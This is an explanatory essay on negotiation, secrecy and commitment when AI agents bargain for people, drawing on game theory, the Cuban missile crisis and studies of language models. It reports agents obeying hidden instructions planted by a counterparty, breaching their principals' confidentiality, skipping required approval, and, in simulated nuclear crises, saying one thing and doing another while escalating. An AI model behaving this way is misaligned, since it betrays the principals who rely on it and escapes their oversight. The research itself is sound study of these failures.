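An agent is "faithful" in a scenario if it reaches the right outcome, which is sometimes to walk away, without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality.

Liu's careful rule-based agent was faithful in 92 percent of the test scenarios. When it stated its limit but otherwise kept the same strategy, its gain fell from 0.70 to zero. The 17 language models were each faithful in between 6 and 75 percent of scenarios. Of the agreements they reached, 48 percent involved at least one breach, and 96 percent of the worst model's did. A firm that judged its agent by how many deals it closed would not notice these breaches.

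The hidden instructions are a particular problem for private channels because a counterparty could use the channel to extract what the principal wanted to hide. Depending on the model, agents obeyed them in 5 to 57 percent of the episodes that contained one. Liu tried remedies on only one model, and neither better prompts nor a safeguard in the code helped much. The strongest commercial models might do considerably better, since all 17 models tested were open-weight, some were very small, and Liu had switched off or limited their private reasoning.

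An agent that never states its limit can still reveal it through its offers, and Liu's confidentiality checks do not cover this kind of leak. If a seller's agent asks for 85, then 80, 77 and 76, the buyer can reasonably guess that the seller's floor is 75.

### Records that leak and messages that lack authority

Robert Kennedy could hand back a letter, but an AI agent's messages usually pass through the computers of several companies, any of which may store them, and the counterparty keeps its own copy. Some products, such as Grok Bot, create a transcript automatically, and a court can order a firm to hand over its records.

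The risk of a leak weakens a private demand even if no leak ever happens. In the example of the sealed letter, let *L* be the chance that the public finds out that its government gave in. Yielding then costs 40 + 20*L* on average, and the neighbour yields only if

*p* > 0.8 + 0.4*L*.

If a private demand has a 25 percent chance of leaking, the recipient has to be more than 90 percent sure that the sender is serious for the demand to succeed. If the chance of a leak is 50 percent or higher, no private demand can succeed. Timing also matters, because a leak the week before a board meeting can prevent the deal, while one thirty years later may interest only historians.

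The counterparty must also believe that the principal stands behind a private message. Dobrynin had good reason to believe that Robert Kennedy spoke for the president. Kennedy was the president's brother, went straight from their meeting to see him, and left Dobrynin a direct telephone number for the White House. A supplier who reads "my client could live with 80" from an AI agent has much less evidence. The client may have authorized the message, but the agent may also have misread its mandate or followed an instruction that someone else planted.

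A principal could remove that doubt by digitally signing the mandate, but a signed statement that she will accept 80 is the sort of document Robert Kennedy refused to leave behind. It might be better for her to sign a statement that the agent may negotiate on her behalf but that leaves out her limits. The supplier would still not know whether she would honour a particular offer until she or her agent accepted it. Or a person on her side could confirm the offer by telephone, as Robert Kennedy's two colleagues could have done for him. That works for a large contract but is impractical for thousands of small ones.

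### Agents that forget

A human negotiator can't choose to forget a concession, but Schlegel and Sun (2025) propose in *Conditional Recall* that software could. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and proves it has done so. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that is meant to be closed even to the computer's owner. The processor can issue a cryptographic certificate showing which program is running inside, so both sides can check, before revealing anything, that the program will delete what the agent learns if no deal follows. Schlegel and Sun cite evidence that running a model this way on recent Nvidia chips slows it by no more than 7 percent.

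One of Schlegel and Sun's examples is the sale of information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but once he has seen it he has no need to pay. An agent could inspect it for him and then forget it unless he bought it. Schlegel and Sun also apply the idea to bargaining, where people delay concessions because they don't want a reputation for being soft. The buyer who has called 75 his final offer for the machine could have his agent offer 80 inside the sealed environment. If the seller's agent refused and forgot the offer, the seller would never learn that 75 was a bluff. This would answer one of the main objections to using an agent to back down quietly, which is that the counterparty remembers it.

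Forgetting afterwards doesn't protect a limit during the talks, however. Liu's scripted counterparty exploited a disclosed limit immediately. To prevent that, both principals could give their limits to a program that sets the price halfway between them. If the seller's limit were 60 and the buyer's 100, the price would be 80. But the seller would have a reason to enter 80 instead of 60, which would raise the price to 90 but lose the sale if the buyer's limit were only 70.

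Failed talks also reveal information. Suppose the seller will accept no less than 75, and she thinks the most the buyer will pay is either 100 or 70. If both principals enter their true limits and the program reports no deal, she knows that his limit is 70, even if the agents retain nothing from the talks.

The scheme also requires trust in the processor's manufacturer and in whoever checked that the program deletes everything. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by observing details such as the timing of memory use. The principals must also stay out of the talks. If the seller's agent stops to ask her whether she would take 80, she will remember the offer even after the program deletes it. The agents therefore need full authority to settle or walk away by themselves. That is a lot of authority to give to software that, in Liu's tests,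 often failed to ask for approval when its mandate required it.

### Who bears the cost of secrecy

Turkey gave up its missiles without being party to the bargain over them. The Turkish general staff were reluctant, and the United States had to promise more military aid to persuade them. The secrecy also misled Americans. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022) describes a Pentagon study of the crisis that drew the wrong conclusions because its authors did not know about the trade. A government that hides its concessions may lead its own officials to believe that firmness alone was enough.

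Commercial secrecy can harm outsiders too. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* examines disputes at the World Trade Organization, which encourages governments to settle in private consultations. It accepts evidence that privacy makes a settlement more likely, but argues that privacy also lets governments strike deals at other countries' expense. *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, by Agranov and Tergiman, reports a laboratory experiment in which participants who had to compete used private messages to seek favours from whoever held power. When all messages had to be public, they competed less and the outcomes were more equal. AI agents could make such deals easier to arrange. A sealed environment that helps a buyer and a seller compromise would be just as effective in helping two suppliers fix prices.

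The principal can also lose out. Liu could find breaches in 48 percent of agreements only because the test logged every message. A principal whose agent forgets all failed negotiations can't find out whether the agent revealed her limit, obeyed a planted instruction or turned down a good offer.

As a middle option between full publicity and no record, the agent could keep an encrypted log that only the principal and an auditor can open. An independent auditor is not usually one of the people who would punish the principal for backing down. The log might leak, but if it adds a 10 percent chance that the public finds out, the belief needed for the sealed letter to work rises only from 0.80 to 0.84. For most commercial negotiations, that increase seems worth accepting in order to be able to check what the agent did.

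## Delegation and automation as ways of binding oneself

Excuses and private channels help a negotiator retreat, but sometimes it is better to make retreat impossible and let the other side see that. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) made this argument famous. It matters for AI agents because software can keep following an instruction after its owner has second thoughts.

### The negotiator who cannot concede

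The argument comes from Schelling (1956), *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became the book's second chapter. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If he just says he won't pay more, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes a legally binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would now gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. The seller can see that he would rather walk away, so she has to take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling sums up the paradox by saying that "weakness is often strength" in bargaining.

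Schelling points out a flaw in the bet. The seller can find the third party and offer him a small sum to release the buyer. The third party has good reason to accept, because he gets nothing if she sells for $16,000. The buyer could make this harder by betting with many people, since the seller would then have to find and pay off all of them.

A representative with limited authority can achieve the same thing without a bet. Suppose a board of directors has authorized its representative to pay at most $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, there is nobody she can persuade to pay more. Schelling adds that a representative may have its own reasons to stand firm. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it needs a reputation for toughness in later claims.

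Limited authority also protects people from threats. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, and a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing recorded grades. A caller has little reason to threaten a customer-service agent that cannot refund more than $50 or pass the case to anyone who can.

### Deals that someone else must approve

A negotiator can also point to people who still have to approve the deal. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international talks as a two-level game. The negotiators reach a tentative agreement, and each then needs enough support at home to ratify it. Putnam calls the agreements that would get this support a side's win-set. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap. A side with a small win-set can often get better terms, because its negotiator can truthfully say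 that a less favourable deal would be rejected at home. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the new treaty.

Suppose the buyer of the machine would pay up to 100, but his board won't approve more than 75. The bargaining range shrinks from 60–100 to 60–75, which removes the prices he liked least. If the board's limit is 55, however, there is no sale. Putnam illustrates this danger with the long negotiation between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands. One side or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons, and once it was clear that the win-sets did not overlap, he writes, war became virtually inevitable.

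A small win-set also makes a negotiator's promises less reliable. He may agree to something in good faith and then fail to get it ratified, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Other governments find it hard to tell whether he couldn't get the agreement ratified or changed his mind, particularly since he can blame his legislature in either case.

Ratification differs from a fixed mandate because constituents compare an actual deal with no deal. In Putnam's example, 45 percent of constituents would accept only agreement A, 45 percent would accept only agreement B, and 10 percent would accept either but prefer B. Either agreement would win 55 percent in a yes-or-no vote. But if the constituents choose between A and B beforehand, B wins, and a negotiator with orders to bring back B has to turn down A. A principal who writes an AI agent's mandate before the talks begin could rule out acceptable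 deals in the same way.

If an AI agent says that its principal has to approve the price, the other side can tell it to ask her. Most principals can be reached by text message, whereas Schelling's board could not meet for months. In an ultimatum game run by Pan and colleagues, in which two players divide $100, an agent with a user has to ask that user for guidance before it makes or accepts a proposal. Such an agent can't claim that nobody is available to change its instructions. Ratification still helps a principal who answers to a board or a legislature, but her advantage comes from the difficulty of persuading those people, and the agent adds little to it.

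### When a delegate's instructions bind

Economists have since worked out when a principal can gain by sending a delegate with different aims from her own, a practice they call strategic delegation. In a simplified version of the machine sale, the seller asks for either 95 or 70, and the buyer can only accept or refuse. If the buyer bargains for himself, he will accept 95 because it still leaves him 5 better off, and the seller, knowing this, will ask for 95. He could instead hand the decision to an agent with orders to refuse anything above 70.

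If the seller can see the order and nobody can change it, she asks for 70, and the buyer gains 30. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, proved more generally that when both sides use delegates and everyone knows the delegates' contracts, the right contracts can make any Pareto optimal outcome the only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Both an even split of the gains and a deal that gives one side nearly everything are Pareto optimal, and the result does not predict which the parties will choose.

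Basford, Condorelli and Kasyap (2026), in *Commitment via Third-Party Contracts in Bilateral Trade*, study a seller who faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer from a buyer who doesn't know her costs. A visible, binding contract with an outsider lets her achieve exactly what she could by publicly committing to a rule for which prices to accept at each level of cost. Such a rule is easy to write as a program, which is convenient for anyone who wants to use software as the delegate.

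If the seller can't see the buyer's order, two outcomes are possible. She may expect a strict order and ask for 70, in which case the order is never tested and never loses the buyer a sale. Or she may expect an agent that will accept any price below 100, and ask for 95. According to research summarized in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009), hidden contracts can sustain either kind of outcome if nobody can renegotiate them. But the buyer can't make her expect a strict order, and if he writes one and she asks for 95 anyway, they lose the sale.

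Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, gives conditions under which hidden contracts commit nobody. Everyone must know that the principal can write a contract that fully solves the problems of motivating the agent and sharing risk with it. The principal and the agent must also have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms that a principal writes only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent in its dealings with others.

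An order to an agent doesn't help a buyer bargain if he can cancel it at any moment, because the seller will expect him to cancel it rather than lose the sale. But changing an order usually takes some effort. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2000) models a seller who can send an intermediary to bargain for her. The intermediary can break off the talks and renegotiate his contract with her. Because this takes time, delegation still commits her to some extent, and she always gains from it if the players are patient enough.

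A principal's ignorance can also keep an agent's orders binding. Gerratana and Koçkesen study contracts that the principal and agent can renegotiate after the other side has moved, when the principal can't observe that move. An agent who asks for new orders may be unable to prove that the situation calls for them, so the principal refuses and the original orders stand. Gerratana and Koçkesen show that this can preserve commitment in a simple ultimatum game, but not in every game.

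### Hidden text that its owner can edit

An ordinary AI agent's mandate meets neither condition, because the other side can't inspect it and the principal can rewrite it in seconds. Even if the other side recognizes the product, it can't tell from that what instructions the agent has. Liang and Xu cite a 2025 experiment with human participants in which Imas and colleagues found that the results of delegated bargaining still varied substantially between principals.

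The principal could send the counterparty a copy of the mandate, but a copy doesn't prove which text the agent is using. The sealed processors that Schlegel and Sun describe could certify which text it is. She would also have to avoid revealing her true limit, since Liu's scripted counterparty immediately exploited a limit that was revealed to it. Schelling's buyer also reveals a limit, but only after the bet has lowered it from $20,000 to $16,000.

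Even a certified mandate does not bind a principal who can start a second agent with different instructions, or phone the other side and settle the matter herself. To commit fully, she would have to close off every other route to a deal, which is a lot to do for what may only be a better price on a machine.

The delay in Bester and Sákovics's model largely disappears when a firm can change its agent's mandate by editing a line of text. The firm can restore some of the delay by requiring two signatures to raise the agent's limit, or by leaving the decision to a committee that meets monthly. Bester and Sákovics also find that the gains from delegation are smaller in markets where people can easily search for other partners. If a buyer's software can get prices from twenty suppliers in a minute, a supplier with an inflexible agent may lose the business.

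Live transcripts help a principal supervise her agent, but they could further weaken commitment. A principal who can't follow the talks has some reason to refuse when her agent asks her to loosen its limit, because the agent may have misreported the other side's position. If she can read the messages herself, she has less reason to doubt the agent's account, so it is harder for her to convince the other side that the limit is fixed.

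Katz's exception may give AI agents a more natural source of commitment. A firm has good reason to cap its agent's spending even if the cap doesn't help it bargain, because a counterparty could plant instructions in a message or the model could make an expensive mistake. A supplier who can't see the cap might still expect one, and expect the firm to be careful about raising it. The cap could then make the agent's refusals more believable. Katz's theory concerns agents who need pay and motivation, though, so applying it to software is speculative.

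### A delegate that never yields

Suppose a state in the territorial dispute solves these problems and sends a delegate that no one can recall, which demands the territory and fights if the other side refuses. If the state is unresolved, this is the same gamble as bluffing and then fighting. Its expected value is 100*q* − 30(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that the other side yields, which is positive only if *q* is above 3/13, or about 0.23. The delegate puts the state into lock-in from the start, even without an angry public.

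Visibility matters because it affects *q*. Suppose 40 percent of possible opponents would rather give up the territory than fight. If they can see that the delegate will never yield, they all give in, and sending the delegate is worth 40 − 18 = 22. If they can't see this, most of them may hope that the threat is a bluff. If only 10 percent of opponents yield, the delegate fights the other 90 percent, and the state loses 17 on average. A hidden delegate that nobody can recall therefore persuades hardly anyone and is about as dangerous as a delegate can be. Even a visible delegate can't raise *q* above 0.4, because the other 60 percent of opponents prefer to fight.

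The other side can send such a delegate too. If two flexible delegates would divide the territory evenly, the payoffs are as follows, with the first state's payoff listed first:

| | Second state's delegate is flexible | Second state's delegate never yields |
|---|---|---|
| **First state's delegate is flexible** | 50, 50 | 0, 100 |
| **First state's delegate never yields** | 100, 0 | −30, −30 |

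Each state would like to be the only one with an inflexible delegate. If both send one, each loses 30. If they choose at the same time and neither has an advantage, then in the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each sends an inflexible delegate with a probability of 62.5 percent. They then fight 39 percent of the time, and each gets 18.75 on average, compared with 50 if both sent flexible delegates.

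### The race to commit first

When each state can see what the other has done, whichever commits first has the advantage. Schelling imagines a culture where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If both sides know each other's limits, the first to attach those words to an offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it. He compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks who was last able to prevent an accident. A driver who is visibly going too fast to stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who has to give way. In the territorial dispute, the first state to display an inflexible delegate gets 100, and the other's best response is to yield and get 0.

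This creates a commitment race, which can leave both sides committed to incompatible positions. In Schelling's example, people who bargain by letter may both sign binding offers before either letter arrives. Suppose two equally fast states race to commit, with a 20 percent chance that both do so before hearing from the other. Each can then expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 30 = 34, which is less than it would get from the even split, but a state that stays out of the race while its rival commits gets nothing.

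AI agents could deliver news of a commitment almost instantly, which should make collisions less likely. But they could also make commitments almost instantly, so the net effect is unclear. Schelling also notes that a party known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, since news of the other side's commitment can't deter it. A principal could exploit this by telling her agent to ignore any claim that the other side has committed itself. If both principals did so, neither agent would respond to the other's commitment, and the talks would fail.

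The race also encourages people to commit before they know enough. A seller who fixes her floor at 75 before meeting any buyers may lose one who can pay only 70, but if she waits to find out what a buyer can pay, he may commit first.

### Automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether people are more willing to give in to a threat when it is automated. They chose nuclear threats, which are hard to believe when the target can retaliate, because carrying them out would probably bring disaster on the country that made them. Automation removes the possibility that a human leader might hesitate at the last moment, since a computer will launch whenever its programmed conditions are met. The closest historical example, the Soviet Dead Hand system, was only partly automated. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and had lost contact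 with the leadership, it would transfer launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker.

The experimental scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that artificial intelligence will launch a weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system is on.

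| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the British public | About 1,060 members of the British public | 117 British members of Parliament |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO attacked? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Did it make people less willing to cross Putin's red line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
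| Did it increase the perceived risk of an accidental launch? | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

In the first study, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin would make the decision. Respondents in the automated condition read explicitly that a computer, rather than Putin, would have the final say. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the second study because a real system might include an override, and the effect on willingness to back down was no longer significant. The third study used the second study's wording with members of Parliament. Because there were so few of them, each read both the automated and the non-automated version, in random order.

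Schwartz and Horowitz expected the automated threat to make people more hostile to Russia, but they found no significant increase in perceptions of Russia as a threat or in support for military spending. They suggest that any nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits. This finding gives governments one less reason not to automate their threats.

Members of Parliament were more willing to back down from a threat when a computer was in charge, even though they did not find it more believable. One explanation Schwartz and Horowitz offer is that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates in that case, since the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer as they might with a person. Even if their best guess was 39 percent either way, the extra uncertainty may have made them more cautious about risking a nuclear war.

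The other explanation is that an unprecedented automated system would have made backing down easier to justify to the British public. The system would serve as an excuse, like the new information that Levy and colleagues tested. If this is right, automating a threat both ties the hands of the side that makes it and gives the other side a face-saving exit. The study can't show which explanation is correct.

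A real government would find it much harder than the researchers did to prove that its system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that it would not share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. It would also have a reason to bluff, since pretending to have the system on might bring the same advantage without the danger. They think such a claim could still have some effect if the target thought it had a reasonable chance of being true. They describe the changes they found as meaningful but modest, and argue that the risks of malfunction and hacking are too great for any NATO country to automate a launch.

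The wording of a threat may matter as well as who carries it out. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, also included vague threats that did not mention nuclear weapons. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones, whether or not they were automated.

These findings are hard to extend to ordinary bargaining. A nuclear threat can work even if the target thinks it is probably empty, because carrying it out would be so terrible, but a failed purchase is usually a small loss. Suppose the seller's agent asks 95 for an item the buyer values at 100. The buyer believes that if he refuses, there is a 39 percent chance that the agent will walk away, and that otherwise it will sell for 80. Refusing is then worth 12.2 to him on average, while accepting is worth 5. If he learns that the agent can't be overruled and raises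 his estimate by 12 points, to 51 percent, refusing is still worth 9.8. He should give in only if he thinks the chance of the agent walking away is above 75 percent.

Automation also removes less doubt from a commercial threat than from a nuclear one, because sellers walk away from buyers every day, whereas people find it hard to believe that a leader would start a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that an automated launch system may be frightening partly because nobody can bargain with it, but a buyer exchanging messages with a language model may reasonably hope to persuade it to give way.

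### People who choose their rules in advance

A principal who binds herself early doesn't have to take a hard line. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch found that people treated others more fairly when they acted through programmable agents than when they acted directly. In related work, they found that delegating to such agents made people think more about long-term consequences and cooperate more. This may be because people rely on social norms when they write instructions. This account of their work comes from *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), which also reports a larger test of the idea.

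Groups of six played a game that resembles preventing climate change. Each player started with 40 units of money and, in each of ten rounds, paid 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common fund. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90 percent chance that they all lost everything. Someone who paid 2 in every round would keep 20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid, each player would have a 10 percent chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. But a player did best by paying nothing while the others reached the target.

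The researchers compared four arrangements:

- In 12 groups, 72 people played for themselves. This comparison group came from an earlier experiment.
- In 15 groups, 90 people each chose one of five ready-made agents before the game and then watched it play. Three of the agents always paid the same amount. The other two adjusted to what the rest of the group had paid in the previous round.
- In 8 groups, 48 people each programmed an agent by setting its first payment and how it would respond to the others' payments. They could tell it, for example, to start with 2, continue as long as the other five together paid at least 10, and otherwise pay nothing.
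- In 16 mixed groups, three people played alongside three agents taken from successful groups in the programming version.

More groups reached the target when people chose or programmed an agent than when they played for themselves. The limited selection of ready-made agents probably did not cause the improvement, since it also appeared when people programmed their own. The improvement was smaller in the mixed groups. Eight or fifteen groups is a small sample, and the pandemic prevented further sessions of the programming and mixed versions.

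Participants also expected agents to contribute less than people, but the published version, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, reports that they were wrong. This mistake could do harm in bargaining, because a principal who expects the other side's agent to be greedy may give her own agent a harsher mandate.

One possible reason for the improvement is that an agent follows its rule even when a person might react out of revenge or fear of betrayal. A player who sees two others paying nothing may stop contributing in anger, even if the group could still reach the target. An agent instructed to continue will keep contributing.

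However, Domingos and colleagues cite several negotiation and trading experiments, the evidence most relevant to haggling, in which people designed agents that behaved less fairly, and more like the self-interested players of game theory, than people do when they deal with each other directly. The difference in results may come from the games themselves. In the collective-risk game, a group that is too selfish will probably lose everything, and participants can see this when they write the rules. In a sale, a higher price benefits the seller as long as the buyer does not walk away. So writing a mandate in advance does not necessarily lead principals to make it moderate.

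The level of detail in the instructions may also matter. Participants in the collective-risk game had to choose an exact rule, so they almost had to think about how their agent would treat the others. A principal who types "get me the best price" makes no such choice, and experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague goals encourage worse behaviour.

When a principal chooses a moderate rule, delegation can protect it from her later moods. Suppose a buyer decides on Monday that 80 is a fair price for a machine and authorizes his agent to pay it. On Thursday, the seller sends an insulting message. In Gottfried and Trager's experiment, hostile words made people less willing to accept a compromise, and a buyer bargaining for himself might have walked out. His agent can still pay 80. But if the buyer reads the message before the sale closes, he can lower the limit to 70 in a few seconds,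 so his commitment to a fair price is no firmer than a commitment to a harsh one would be.

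## Whether language-model agents give ground in simulated crises

Schwartz and Horowitz studied how people respond when a computer controls a nuclear threat. Other researchers have let language models run both sides of an invented crisis and recorded what the models did. A model can ease off in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a state has seized part of a disputed territory, is shelling the rest, and has threatened to invade by Friday. If it stops the shelling, it is acting less aggressively. If it hands back some of the land, it is giving ground. If it lets Friday pass without invading, it has backed down from its threat. A state can do any one of these without the other two, and most simulations measure only the first.

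### Eight options that no model chose

The most detailed study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

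On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over. The models picked their actions from a menu of 30 verbal descriptions. Each description had a number that the models could not see, ranging from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for returning all forces to their positions before the crisis, to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

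Eight of the options had negative numbers. The mildest were a symbolic gesture of restraint and a proposal for a ceasefire, and the other six ran from a minor pullback to surrender. No model chose any of them in any game. The least escalatory action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which models chose 45 times, or 6.9 percent of the time. In an essay about the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that models "would reduce violence levels, but never actually give ground".

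Even returning to pre-crisis positions could be a tactic. In one game, the prompt included a warning that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. Claude doubted the intelligence and opened by withdrawing its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Gemini then de-escalated too, and Claude gradually increased the pressure and won outright.

The models were much more willing to drop a threat than to concede anything. Payne compared each signal with the action that accompanied it:

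| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action milder than the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Action about as aggressive as the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action more aggressive than the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Conciliatory options chosen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the closest the study comes to counting withdrawn threats, but it is imperfect. The opponent had not yet seen the signal when the model acted, so the model had announced one thing and done another without meeting any resistance to its threat. Payne also treats a gap of less than 50 points as a match, so a model that signalled artillery exchanges (60) and then imposed limited sanctions (20) would count as having matched its signal.

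The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and 241 of them came from GPT-5.2. Opponents became less aggressive on the next turn after 27 percent of these threats. Payne does not count how many threats the models carried out, but reports that GPT-5.2 consistently did less than it had threatened, and that its opponents learned to discount what it said. Claude wrote of GPT-5.2 that "their own repeated de-escalation undermines their deterrent threats". Fearon's theory would predict roughly this loss of credibility, although here the only audience was the opponent.

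Opponents also rarely de-escalated after nuclear strikes, where de-escalating means only that their next action was less aggressive. Payne's essay says that opponents de-escalated just 25 percent of the time after a model used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. In the paper, however, the 25 percent refers to all 268 nuclear-level actions that had an observable response, including alerts and deployments. For actual nuclear use, the paper's main text gives 18 percent and an appendix gives 4 cases out of 28, or 14 percent.

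The models never used accidents as an excuse to back down. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the simulation would replace the action with a more extreme one, and only that model was told that this was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts suggested that the models consider telling their opponents, but no model ever said that an escalation had been unintended. A human leader could have cited the accident to back down without seeming weak, as the presidents in the experiments by Levy and colleagues did by citing new information.

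### What a concession would have earned

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. We should check whether conceding could have benefited a player before accepting either explanation.

Payne's rules gave a model almost no chance to give ground. On each turn, the side that acted more aggressively took territory from the other, and the bigger the gap between the two actions, the more it took. A side won outright if it led by 5 points, and if time ran out, the side that was ahead won. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the rules set no separate penalty for dead civilians or ruined cities. The players could not agree to divide the territory and stop, and a side that surrendered lost the game.

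This removes the reason to bargain in Fearon's account of war, which is that both sides lose by fighting. Suppose an agent is losing and thinks a nuclear strike has a 20 percent chance of turning the game around. In Payne's game, conceding gives it no chance of winning, so it should strike. Now suppose the territory is worth 100, each side loses 30 in a war, and the opponent would accept a settlement that leaves the agent's state with 25. Striking is worth 100 × 0.2 − 30 = −10 and settling is worth 25, so by the same reasoning the agent should now give ground.

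The prompts, like the rules, discouraged backing down. In one scenario, allies had said that "backing down or appearing weak" would make them reconsider their commitments. In two others, the established power read that "backing down triggers a cascade of challenges globally". The prompts presented these audience costs as certain and enormous, whereas Snyder and Borghard found that real ones are usually small. The simulation contained no allies who could defect, so the penalty existed only in the text, but the models still treated it as real. In one game, Claude justified a huge nuclear escalation by writing that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve".

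The leaders' biographies added to the pressure. One described a young president worried about appearing weak, and the other a party leader who had staked his reputation on challenging the established order. A model that planned to act less aggressively than it expected its opponent to also had to explain why this was "strategically optimal". A model that planned to match or exceed its opponent had to explain why it accepted the risk, which is probably easier to write. The models also had none of the exits that Kennedy and Khrushchev used. They could write anything in their public statements, but they had no private channel, no mediator and no way to make a trade binding.

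Payne considers the objection that the historical framing steered the models. He replies that each model played both sides, and that the three behaved very differently in the same scenarios. In one alliance scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. This is a good argument that differences in aggression come from the models. It does not apply to the refusal to concede, because none of the three models, each from a different company, conceded in any game, so the game itself may well be the cause.

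The rules can't explain everything, though. GPT-5.2 was often willing to lose. In the open-ended games it let other models take territory turn after turn rather than match them, but it never chose to give up ground. A player like that had little reason to avoid proposing a ceasefire. Models chose to return to pre-crisis positions 45 times but never chose a symbolic gesture, which was only 5 points lower on a hidden scale that goes up to 1,000. The wording of the scenarios may account for this, since an option labelled "Minimal Concession" looks unattractive to a leader who has just read that appearing weak means disaster. Or the models may have a real aversion to anything called a concession.

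The game's design seems to explain most of the models' refusal to give up territory, but their own tendencies may partly explain why they refused to make even token gestures. A researcher could test this fairly easily by keeping Payne's menu, rewarding negotiated settlements, and removing the sentences about appearing weak from half of the games. Commercial evidence suggests that the models would then behave quite differently. In Liang and Xu's procurement talks, where both firms could gain from a contract, language models nearly always reached agreement.

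### What changes when time runs out

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. The median of its most aggressive action in each game rose from 175 (deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a final warning). Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline.

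One game shows how earlier retreats can make a later threat more dangerous. For most of a 20-turn crisis, GPT-5.2 took milder action than it signalled. On turn 18 it signalled a direct nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19, Gemini noted these "say-do" gaps and predicted another conventional attack. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini's forecast was reasonable given GPT-5.2's record, but that record came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover.

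All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the tournament. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two cases came from GPT-5.2, which had chosen a less extreme action both times before an accident escalated it. A forum post mockingly titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes how Payne designed and interpreted the accident rule.

It is hard to know how much of GPT-5.2's change to attribute to the deadline, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. The wording of some deadline scenarios came close to recommending nuclear war. According to one, success required "decisive nuclear action", and according to another, "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

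Still, the deadline probably explains part of this behavior. In the scenario about mining rights, the models were told that whoever held more territory on turn 15 would win everything. The prompt did not mention nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 used them in both of its games there and won both. In one game, it was behind on the final turn and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", which was correct under the winner-takes-all rule.

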